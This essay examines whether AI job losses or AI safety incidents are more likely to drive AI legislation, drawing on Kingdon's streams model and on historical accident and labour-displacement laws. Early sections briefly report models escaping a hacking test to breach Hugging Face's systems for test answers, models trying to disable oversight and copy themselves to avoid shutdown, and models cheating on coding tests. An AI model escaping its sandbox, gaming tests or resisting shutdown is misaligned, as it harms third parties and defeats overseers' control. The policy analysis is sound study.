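# Whether job losses or safety incidents will drive AI law, and why it matters

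## What does it mean for a harm to drive a law?

State lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI. The bills covered subjects as different as faked videos, biased software, and AI systems that escape control. Two worries could prompt larger laws. One is that AI will take over people's work, and the other is that AI systems will cause serious accidents or act against the people who run them.

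Two bills from the summer of 2026 show how differently lawmakers can respond to safety incidents and job losses. In July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the federal government order a company to shut down a dangerous model. In August three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would tax AI use to pay for public jobs. Neither measure addresses the other harm. A government that could shut down a model for breaking into another company's computers would still need a different law to help an accountant who lost a job to software.

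### The harms

Labour displacement means people losing jobs, hours or pay because machines or AI do their work. It includes cases without layoffs, such as a translator who keeps every client but now corrects machine drafts at half the old rate. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from his office, Congressman Greg Casar, the tax bill's lead sponsor, pointed to layoffs at major technology companies, law firms and banks.

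A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits people set for it, even if no one is hurt. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a July 2026 breach as the most prominent recent case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills. The models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal system, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The models were in internal deployment, which means a developer's use of its own model, for instance in research, before or without releasing it.

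Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. One example is a terrorist group using AI to develop a biological weapon. Misalignment is a narrower term for an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute described controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

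Catastrophic risk and misalignment are easy to confuse, and a law can cover one and miss the other. A model used by terrorists might do exactly what its users ask, which is catastrophic risk without misalignment. A model that cheats on a coding test is misaligned in a small way but threatens nobody's life. Small incidents can still matter politically if they serve as warning shots, which are AI incidents short of catastrophe that show people a larger danger is real. Lieu's office treated the Hugging Face breach as a warning shot, writing that the danger of frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) "is no longer theoretical".

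### Three meanings of "drive"

A trigger is a harm, or the fear of one, that gets legislators to take up a subject they had ignored or pass a bill that had stalled. It can also shape what the bill requires, but a harm can do one of these things without doing the others.

School shootings in the United States capture attention but do not often change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) attributes this partly to rival groups flooding the debate with their own versions of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock over oil spill legislation that was already before Congress, and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

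Lieu tried for the same effect in August 2026. In an interview that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) republished, he cited further hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the Kill Switch Act that year. The bill was already written, so new incidents could help it pass or prompt amendments, but they could not have inspired it. A law's wording determines whether it covers misalignment, and the event that won the votes may have had very little influence on that wording.

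### Kingdon's streams

The best-known explanation of how a law's wording and the event that prompts the law can have separate origins comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon started from an idea in organisation theory that problems and solutions often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to work from 1972. In the resulting model, three "streams" run through a political system more or less separately (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, *Travelling Far and Wide?*, 2022).

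The problem stream consists of conditions that somebody wants the government to treat as problems. Policymakers learn of them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from sudden events such as severe accidents, and from feedback on existing programmes. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often without a particular crisis in mind. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values and looks likely to win a majority. The political stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians believe the public mood to be.

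Occasionally a short "policy window" opens because an indicator worsens sharply, a crisis hits, the government changes or the public mood shifts. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and money in an idea, then try to attach their ready-made proposal to the current problem, which Herweg and colleagues describe as "solutions looking for suitable problems". If they succeed, the proposal reaches the agenda. To pass it, sponsors must still assemble a majority through package deals and concessions, and the text can change again.

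On this account, much depends on which proposals are ready when an opportunity to legislate arises. If a wave of layoffs comes when the only finished proposals are taxes and retraining schemes, legislators will probably pass some of those. If a proposal for testing AI models is also ready, an advocate may try to present it as a response to the layoffs, even though it would not save any jobs.

Critics complain that researchers apply the model loosely and define its terms inconsistently, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Windows are also easier to identify after a law has passed than to predict. Kingdon based the model on American politics. Other researchers have since applied it to parliamentary systems and the European Union, but Herweg and colleagues point out that a government that censors the media may be able to ignore even a major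 accident.

### Sudden harm and slow harm

Unemployment is a textbook indicator, and a severe accident is a textbook focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Kingdon used the term broadly, for symbols and politicians' personal experiences as well as disasters. Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A "potential focusing event" is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

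The Hugging Face breach meets most of these conditions, but job losses from AI mostly do not. They happen at different times across firms and towns, with no single event that everyone hears about, and employers can give other reasons for them. Somebody has to collect the figures and argue that AI explains them, and opponents can blame interest rates instead.

The distinction between indicators and events has limits, though. DeLeo and colleagues studied how COVID-19 affected the agendas of Congress and *The New York Times*, and found that it dominated both although it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. They propose a continuum between indicators and events, based on how fast the harm accumulates and how long it lasts. When cases mount quickly, people start to treat the whole count as a single event, and milestones such as 100,000 deaths attract more notice than the daily figures.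 An unemployment rate that passed 10 percent within a few months might have a similar effect. A single disaster tends not to open a window for policy change, but several over time may.

DeLeo and colleagues examined the pandemic laws Congress enacted between March and August 2020 and found money for testing, loans, sick pay and unemployment benefits, but no attempt to prevent the next pandemic. They compare this kind of law to disaster relief. A fast, lasting wave of AI layoffs would resemble COVID-19 more than an oil spill, so it might lead to plenty of law, most of it relief. This prediction extrapolates from one crisis in one country, which the researchers studied while it was still going on.

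### Four checks on a causal claim

Politicians and journalists often say that some harm "led to" a law. Four questions help to test the claim:

1. Does the timing fit? A law that came before an event cannot be a response to it, though it may be a response to the fear of such an event.
2. What reasons did the sponsors give? These are useful but cheap, since a sponsor has every motive to mention whatever is in the news.
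3. Did the bill, or something close to it, exist before the harm? If so, the harm may have helped it along but did not inspire it.
4. Did the text change afterwards? This is the most direct evidence that a harm shaped the content of a law.

The sponsors of the *AI Kill Switch Act* cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill on July 23, but the breach may not have prompted the draft. The posted draft is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' part in it. The wording also doesn't fit the breach closely. The bill's definition of a reportable incident leaves out events within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach grew out of a structured test, though lawyers could argue over whether a model that has escaped its test is still inside it. The sponsors also cited an episode in June,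 when the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two models from the developer Anthropic. That episode was early enough that it could have prompted the draft.

The third check can mislead on its own. DeLeo and colleagues list January 24, 2019 as the introduction date of the CARES Act, the $2 trillion pandemic relief law of March 2020. That date belongs to an unrelated bill whose contents legislators later replaced, not to a bill that anticipated COVID-19. Only the fourth check reveals the replacement.

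Feared harms are harder to date because there is no accident to count from. Casar argued for an AI tax in *The American Prospect* before introducing the bill, and the case for the tax rests heavily on forecasts of mass unemployment. When the harm is a forecast, the other three checks matter more.

### Where law can act

Laws can apply while a developer builds a model, while people use it, or after it causes damage. Development rules cover how developers build, test and secure a model, including before its release. Two state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are mostly development rules. LawAI describes both as requiring large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Congress could displace them through preemption, in which a national law overrides state or regional laws on the same subject.

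Deployment rules determine who may use a finished AI system, and where and how they may use it. Illinois, for example, prohibits the use of discriminatory AI in hiring. Compensation law provides money, retraining or insurance to people who have been harmed, as unemployment insurance does, without regulating the technology.

Some measures fit more than one of these categories. Casar's tax would pay for jobs, which is compensation, but it would also make replacing a worker with AI more expensive. LawAI notes the same overlap in liability law, where damages repay the victim and the threat of paying them makes companies more careful.

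LawAI also says the case for prevention is strongest when a harm can't be undone or moves too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, and they may restrict a great deal of harmless activity. Waiting lets them learn from real cases, but people are injured in those cases. By this reasoning, compensation law works tolerably well for job losses, since money makes up for part of the loss, but badly for catastrophic risk, since few people may be left to compensate after mass death.

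### Other origins of AI law

Lawmakers have reasons to make AI law besides job losses and safety incidents. LawAI sorts AI harms into six categories, including invasions of privacy, biased decisions and psychological harm. Lawmakers can also act on expert warnings before much has gone wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* dates the opening of a policy window to 2022, before most of the large-scale dangerous capabilities that worried people had appeared.

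Rivalry between countries can also drive AI law. Governments use export controls largely to keep technology from foreign competitors, yet the Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic's models. Local grievances can drive laws too. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* reports that in August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity for large data centres, with public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste clean-up among the possible uses of the money. The complaint behind such a bill is about how a data centre affects its neighbours, regardless of what its models can do.

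Triggers can also combine. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports on a conference panel in Dublin about which "shock event" might force governments to act. The panel chose to discuss cyberattacks, harm to children and critical infrastructure failures rather than job losses. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the discussion, said that the biggest event does not always produce new regulation, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and "how shocks combine" also matter. A law that followed a month of both layoffs and cyberattacks would need the four checks for each harm.

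## What laws have followed deadly accidents?

Four American cases show how differently accidents can lead to laws: a factory fire, a series of mine explosions, a poisonous medicine, and a reactor accident that killed nobody outright. All four are famous partly because new rules followed them, so the comparison should also include disasters after which legislators did very little.

### The Triangle fire

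On March 25, 1911, fire broke out at the Triangle Waist Company, which made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York. Workers on the ninth floor found exits illegally locked, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh. The US Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* puts the death toll at 146.

Campaigners first asked for an inquiry rather than a particular law. A Committee on Safety, formed after a mass meeting at the Metropolitan Opera, lobbied legislators in the state capital. A recent fire in the state house had made them more receptive. On June 30, fourteen weeks after the Triangle fire, a law created the Factory Investigating Commission, which could summon witnesses and investigate sanitation and occupational disease as well as fire. Its leaders, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, were powerful legislators who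 could steer its proposals through the legislature. The commission held 59 public hearings, sent staff into 3,385 workplaces and drafted 26 bills.

The Department of Labor credits the commission with 20 laws on workplace health and safety, while PBS counts 33 on labour conditions more broadly. The commission's own list, which appears in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), begins with the registration of factories and physical examinations for children.

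The timing and text of these laws support the claim that the fire caused them well, since the commission was created after the fire and then wrote the bills. But many of the bills had little to do with fire. Abram Elkus, the commission's chief counsel, told its first hearing that factory sanitation and industrial disease were "by far the most important" problems before it. Investigators visited 359 chemical plants and found fan-driven ventilation in only 41. The new code covered ventilation, sanitation and machine guards because reformers used the fire to legislate on slower harms.

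The Department of Labor's history also mentions workmen's compensation among the reforms of the period, but that reform began before the fire. New York passed a compensation law in 1910. The state's highest court struck it down the day before the fire, and the legislature later passed another.

Employers fought back after the commission's strongest ally, Governor William Sulzer, lost office in 1913. Their supporters introduced bills to narrow the legal definition of "factory" and to hand enforcement to local authorities. Many passed, but the code survived because the governor at the time vetoed all but one.

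### Coal mines from Monongah to Farmington

A larger death toll in coal mining led to much less law. In December 1907, an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners by the official count, though the Department of Labor gives 354. Congress created a Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study the causes of accidents, but gave it no power to inspect mines. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines only in 1941, after further explosions, and they still could not order an operator to fix anything.

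In December 1951, a coal mine explosion in West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 men. The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 let inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger, but it exempted the smallest mines and set no fines for breaking the safety rules themselves.

On November 20, 1968, an explosion at Farmington, a few miles from Monongah, killed 78 miners, and television carried pictures of the burning mine across the country. Thirteen months later President Nixon signed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. The Act required at least four inspections a year of every underground coal mine and two of every surface mine. It imposed fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones, and limited the coal dust in the air that miners breathed.

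The Farmington explosion revived an existing proposal. The Johnson administration had sent Congress a mine safety bill in September 1968, two months before the explosion, and Congress had not acted on it. The sponsors of the 1969 Act talked about Farmington, but the Act also paid benefits to miners disabled by black lung, the disease that comes from years of inhaling coal dust, which the explosion doesn't explain. In February 1969 some 40,000 West Virginia miners had gone on strike over the disease. Congress was already working on a mine bill because of the explosion, and the strikers got it to cover a disease that develops slowly as well.

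The strongest of these laws followed the smallest of the three explosions. One plausible reason is that by 1968 there was a federal inspectorate, decades of accident records and a well-known list of gaps in the 1952 Act. In 1907 there was no federal mine safety agency to strengthen.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The modern American system of drug approval dates from 1938, but the bill behind it was already four years old when the disaster happened. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it in June 1933 at the initiative of Rexford Tugwell, an official at the Department of Agriculture, which then contained the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Consumer writers had helped build support for reform with a bestseller on dangerous products. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937, and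 the House passed one in 1936, but that attempt failed in a dispute over which agency should police advertising. Cavers thought some law was always likely to pass. Its opponents mostly wanted to weaken it enough that they could accept it.

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company's pharmacist had checked the mixture for appearance, flavour and fragrance but had not tested it on animals. Cavers put the deaths at no fewer than 73 and possibly more than 90. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), written for Congress, gives 107.

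The FDA tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons on the market, but its only legal ground for doing so was that the product was called an "elixir" and lacked the alcohol an elixir has to contain. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* notes that Massengill paid $26,100 in fines for the misleading name, and would have committed no crime if it had called the product a "solution".

The deaths changed how the bill treated new drugs. The 1933 drafters had kept the FDA as a policing body that acted after a product was on sale, and Cavers believed that a general licensing system would have had no chance in Congress. He wrote that the disaster might well have happened even if one of the earlier bills had passed. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced separate bills on new drugs, and a House committee added Chapman's to the main bill. Under the new section,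 a manufacturer had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's composition and its production methods before selling it. Lehnhard points out that the section did not cover drugs already on the market or require proof that a new drug worked.

The idea of requiring approval before sale already existed. According to *Less Is More*, a history of Norwegian drug policy, Norway had required it since 1928 and Sweden since 1935. The United States had licensed vaccines and similar products since 1902, after contaminated batches killed children. The later deaths made it possible to pass a law requiring approval for ordinary medicines.

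The opponents kept winning on other parts of the bill. In March 1938, about five months after the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had argued against heavier penalties. Apple growers, who feared tighter limits on pesticide residues, then persuaded a House committee to let companies challenge regulations in any federal district court. The Secretary of Agriculture wrote that he would rather keep the old law than accept the bill with that clause. The House passed the bill anyway, and negotiators softened the clause before the final vote.

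Accounts differ on how the disaster affected the bill. According to the FDA's own history, a public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, claims only that the deaths hastened a law whose main disputes were mostly over. Cavers saw little sign of an outcry. He found that *The New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

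*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines the common belief that regulation follows public anger at a dramatic event, which scholars have used to explain cases from *The Jungle* to thalidomide. The paper studies one law, passed in 1938, using archival material from the FDA, congressional committees, the American Medical Association and Copeland's papers. Carpenter developed the argument further in his 2010 book, *Reputation and Power*. According to a review in Asterisk magazine, the book argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the law and shaped the story of the deaths to suit their case. The poisonings received limited coverage at first, and the review says most victims were African-American men whom the press largely ignored. Sympathy grew after a report, written with help from the Department of Agriculture, drew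 attention to the death of a young white girl.

Cavers's account of the drafts suggests that Congress would have passed a food and drug law without the disaster, but probably with no section on new drugs. Archives are less useful on this question because, although they are good evidence of who wrote what and when, they can't show what Congress would have done if nobody had died.

### Three Mile Island

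On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, describes the radiation release as negligible and reports no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

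Most of the response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using powers it already had. It licensed every commercial reactor in the country, so it could demand better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans without a major new statute. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny set much of the direction for these changes. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results among the companies so that they press each other to improve.

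The timing fits for all of these, but less well for the collapse in reactor building, which The Option Space also lists as a consequence. Utilities had been cancelling plants since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Some of the new rules had also been proposed before the accident. A federal task force recommended emergency planning zones ten miles around each plant in December 1978, and the regulator made them binding in 1980. The accident had a clearer effect on the rules about people. Until then, regulators had concentrated on equipment, but Kemeny's commission concluded that the main problems lay with training, procedures and management.

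### Disasters that changed little

Birkland found that the type of disaster matters a good deal. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock, whereas Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to a debate that was already highly polarised. The Option Space calls Three Mile Island's domestic impact "immense", but it counts changes in regulation and industry practice as well as politics. The oil spill did more visible damage, and the opponents in that debate were also less entrenched, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

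A mass poisoning in 1930 is the closest match for the sulfanilamide case. A Boston firm had adulterated "jake", a ginger extract that people bought for its alcohol during Prohibition. Thousands of Americans who drank it lost the use of their legs. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a history of American health policy, two partners in the firm received fines and probation, and one later went to prison. Public policy did not change. An association that claimed 30,000 victims as members asked for federal compensation and got none.

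Both products were toxic liquids sold under the same weak 1906 law, and jake injured far more people. But neighbours and even some victims blamed the drinkers, whereas nobody could blame a child for taking prescribed medicine. Campaigners in 1930 also had no reform bill before Congress to attach the case to. The later law had both public sympathy and a bill already in Congress behind it, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of each.

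Legislators can also pass a law and then let it lapse. After a yellow fever epidemic killed thousands of people in the Mississippi Valley in 1878, Congress created a National Board of Health in 1879 and gave it quarantine powers, but did not renew them in 1883. Gray and Jenkins (2021) analysed the roll-call votes and concluded that Republicans, and conservatives outside the South, had accepted the board temporarily as an emergency measure. As years passed without a serious epidemic, most of them, especially those from states with no recent outbreak, stopped supporting a federal body that could interrupt trade. New York's factory code faced similar objections about the cost to business, but an organised coalition supported it and the governor was willing to use the veto.

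### Treaties after warning shots

Some accidents lead to agreements between countries. The Option Space examined Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the damage to the ozone layer and COVID-19 to see when warning shots produce treaties, with future AI incidents in mind. It chose these cases because they were well documented, often came up in discussions of AI governance, and varied in how much cooperation followed.

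Chernobyl led to new international law the fastest. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and fallout spread across Europe before the Soviet Union admitted to an accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. The Option Space gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and counted the Soviet Union among its members. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But neither convention required anyone to build or run a safer reactor, and a binding treaty on reactor safety did not follow until 1994. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

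In 1974 scientists warned that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers held off regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. By then the United Nations had a negotiating framework in place, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. The protocol has since phased out 98 percent of the chemicals compared with 1990 levels.

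COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the agreement that followed came much more slowly. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. It has no direct means of enforcement, the United States is not part of it, and the rules on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens remained unsettled. Rivalry between the United States and China, and their dispute over the origin of the virus, hindered agreement. The lack of an institution was not the obstacle, since the World Health Organization already existed.

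The Option Space draws on these cases to identify five conditions that make an agreement more likely: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and a solution that is ready to use. Because the conditions come from this handful of cases, the same cases cannot also confirm them. The survey doesn't look for events that met all five conditions and still led to no agreement, and it describes its result as "a rough map", not a predictive model. The condition of a ready solution has the best support from outside the survey, since bills were also waiting in Congress before the sulfanilamide deaths and the Farmington explosion. The Triangle fire is the exception, because the commission did its drafting after the fire.

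### What accident laws tend to contain

Safety standards are the most common element of these laws. New York set them for ventilation, machine guards and fire precautions, the 1969 Act set them for coal dust, and the nuclear regulator set them for training and emergency plans. The laws usually provide for inspection too, because standards are of little use if nobody checks compliance. The exits at the Triangle factory, for example, were illegally locked when the fire started. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA authority to inspect factories, but Congress did not let federal inspectors into coal mines until 34 years after Monongah.

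An official investigation often comes before the rules and helps determine how broad they are. Elkus could turn the New York inquiry towards industrial disease because the legislature had given it a wide mandate. Reporting duties are cheaper and politically easier, which may be why governments agreed on them first after Chernobyl. Payments to victims are less common, and the main example here is the black lung benefits of 1969.

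Approval before sale is the rarest of these measures. Of the four American cases, only the sulfanilamide deaths led to it, although nuclear plants already needed a licence before Three Mile Island. It suits products that a company can test before selling them, and even in 1938 Congress applied it narrowly. Lehnhard explains that, except for certain dyes, the government still had to prove that a substance in food or cosmetics was dangerous after it was on sale. The manufacturer of a new drug had to provide evidence that it was safe before selling it, but could start selling if officials raised no objection within 60 days.

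## What laws have followed job losses from machines and trade?

American legislators have mostly responded to job losses by paying or retraining the workers, without restricting the machines. Tariffs are a large exception. In the earliest famous case of machines replacing workers, in Britain, Parliament neither helped the workers nor restricted the machines. After fires, explosions and poisonings, by contrast, American legislators regulated factories, mines and medicines.

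### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery to protest against low pay and lost work. The first attacks took place in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year, according to the National Archives' *Record revealed*. Luddites also sent petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials and manufacturers.

The Luddites' complaint was only partly about machines. Many Luddites were skilled at using textile machinery, and Slaw's *Luddites and the Law* describes the dispute as one about factory owners' labour practices at a time of general hardship. *Engines of Mischief*, a scholarly chapter, reproduces a letter threatening to burn down premises unless the people working the machines were paid more.

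An English statute of 1551 already prohibited one of these machines, the gig mill, which raised the surface of woollen cloth so that workers could shear it smooth. Cloth workers asked Parliament to enforce the statute, but Parliament suspended it in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. In 1812 the framework knitters, who made stockings, got a bill to regulate their trade through the House of Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it.

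The government sent troops, and the UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of 1812 made it a capital crime to wilfully break a knitting frame or machinery in a wool or cotton mill. Lord Byron opposed the measure in the Lords, blaming the violence on "circumstances of the most unparalleled distress", according to GlobalSpec. In 1813 Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation to a penal colony, for life or at least seven years.

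Very few of these workers could vote, and they could not legally form unions. Parliament banned workers' associations in 1799 and lifted the ban only in 1824, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. The American programmes of the 1960s, by contrast, came from politicians who needed workers' votes and union support.

### The automation scare

The United States had its own scare about machines taking jobs in the 1950s and early 1960s. Unemployment rose from 3.9 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1960, and after two recessions it stayed high even though output recovered. Many people blamed automation. *MDTA*, Kremen's history written for the Department of Labor, describes congressional hearings in 1955 and 1960 at which experts mostly denied that technology would do lasting harm. One witness, Walter Buckingham, explained that the losses were hard to see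 because the displaced worker "is not fired" but is "the one who is not hired."

Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some blamed weak demand, which tax cuts or public spending could fix. Others thought the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs, so extra spending would mostly raise prices. Congress first tried retraining, the remedy for a lack of skills.

The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 paid for courses for unemployed workers and gave many of them a living allowance while they attended. President Kennedy sent Congress a bill in May 1961, but Senator Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania already had one. A state training official had drafted Clark's bill at the headquarters of the American Vocational Association, a lobby for vocational educators. Most of the debate that followed was over whether the Labor Department or the education authorities would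 control the training. The association proposed 34 amendments to Kennedy's bill, and a Senate subcommittee accepted 20 of them.

Retraining appealed to both parties. Liberals saw it as a way to restore people's livelihoods and self-respect, and conservatives hoped it would shorten the unemployment rolls. The Senate passed its version 60 to 31, and the House passed the bill 354 to 62.

Restricting the machines had no comparable support. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* quotes a congressional subcommittee's report that no witness at its hearings on automation had opposed it, not even those from organised labour. Union leaders wanted shorter working weeks, longer holidays and earlier retirement, and expected to get them by bargaining with employers. According to Kremen, they gave even retraining a low priority because they thought stronger demand would create more jobs.

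In *Public Law 87-415* (1962), the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Labor to work on preventing and easing "undesirable manpower effects from automation", but only through programmes of "information and communication". The law's link to automation later weakened. CLASP's *Workforce Timeline* records that Congress amended it to serve other groups, such as people who had dropped out of high school.

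Public anxiety about job losses continued, and in August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the problem. A review in The New York Review of Books said its purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, attributed the high unemployment since the Korean War to slow economic growth. Output per hour had risen by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the previous four decades, but the commissioners thought that good economic policy could keep up with this growth.

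They accepted that some people would still lose their jobs to technology. To help them, they proposed that the government act as an employer of last resort, guarantee every family a minimum income, provide 14 years of free education and help workers move out of declining areas. None of these measures would slow automation, and the chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in an introduction outside the official text that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement".

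Congress enacted neither the job guarantee nor the income floor. Unemployment was about 5 percent when Congress set up the commission. It had fallen to 3.8 percent by the time the report came out, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Bowen credited tax cuts for the drop and expected the Vietnam War to lower unemployment further. High unemployment had put automation on the agenda, so the issue lost much of its urgency as the rate fell.

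### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the longest-running American programme for displaced workers, covered those who lost their jobs to trade, not to machines. Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, trace the first national proposal to David McDonald, the head of the steelworkers' union, in 1954. Kennedy later needed union support to negotiate lower tariffs, so the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 promised help to workers who lost their jobs because of the tariff cuts.

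*Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), an economic analysis of the programme, lists three goals: to ease workers' transition, compensate them for their losses, and "bleed political pressure for protectionism". The third goal matters most here. Politicians offered compensation so that people hurt by imports would not push for limits on them.

The original rules were so strict that no group of workers qualified until 1969. Workers had to show that a tariff cut was the major cause of the imports that put them out of work. The Trade Act of 1974 dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Claims grew quickly, many of them from car and steel workers. In 1981 Congress tightened the test to require that imports be at least as important as any other cause of the layoffs, according to *Trade Adjustment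 Assistance*, a Cato Institute article critical of the program. Congress later restored the 1974 wording.

Workers could get help only if at least three of them, their employer, their union or a state agency petitioned the Department of Labor within a year of the layoffs. The department gave each petition to an investigator in Washington, who could demand confidential company records and usually decided within 60 days. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, lists three grounds for approval: imports had reduced the firm's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or it supplied or bought from a firm affected in either of those ways. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off from a year before the petition until two years after the decision.

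Each worker then claimed benefits through a state agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the benefits in the programme's last years. The government paid for training and help finding work. When ordinary unemployment insurance ran out, workers in training received weekly payments at the same rate, for up to 130 weeks including the weeks on insurance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years.

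Workers who lost their jobs to machines rather than foreign competition got none of this. The Century Foundation has proposed extending the programme to job losses from technology and having the Labor Department keep a list of affected occupations. With such a list, investigators would not have to work out whether software or a weak market had caused a particular layoff.

### Did the assistance work?

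The Labor Department commissioned a large evaluation from the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. The evaluators could not assign workers to the programme at random, because the law entitled everyone in an approved group to benefits. They instead matched participants in 26 states with similar manufacturing workers from the same local areas (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*). Both groups had claimed unemployment insurance after losing their jobs, mostly in 2005 and 2006.

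About 66 percent of participants took some training, compared with 27 percent of the comparison workers, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with 6. But in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison workers and worked slightly fewer weeks. Only 37 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* concluded that the programme left participants, the rest of society and the country as a whole worse off. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* puts the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant and uses the result to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

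Hyman came to a more favourable conclusion by using the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through employment records and estimated that those with approval earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. By the tenth year, they no longer earned more per year. Hyman estimated the programme's rate of return at between zero and 9.1 percent.

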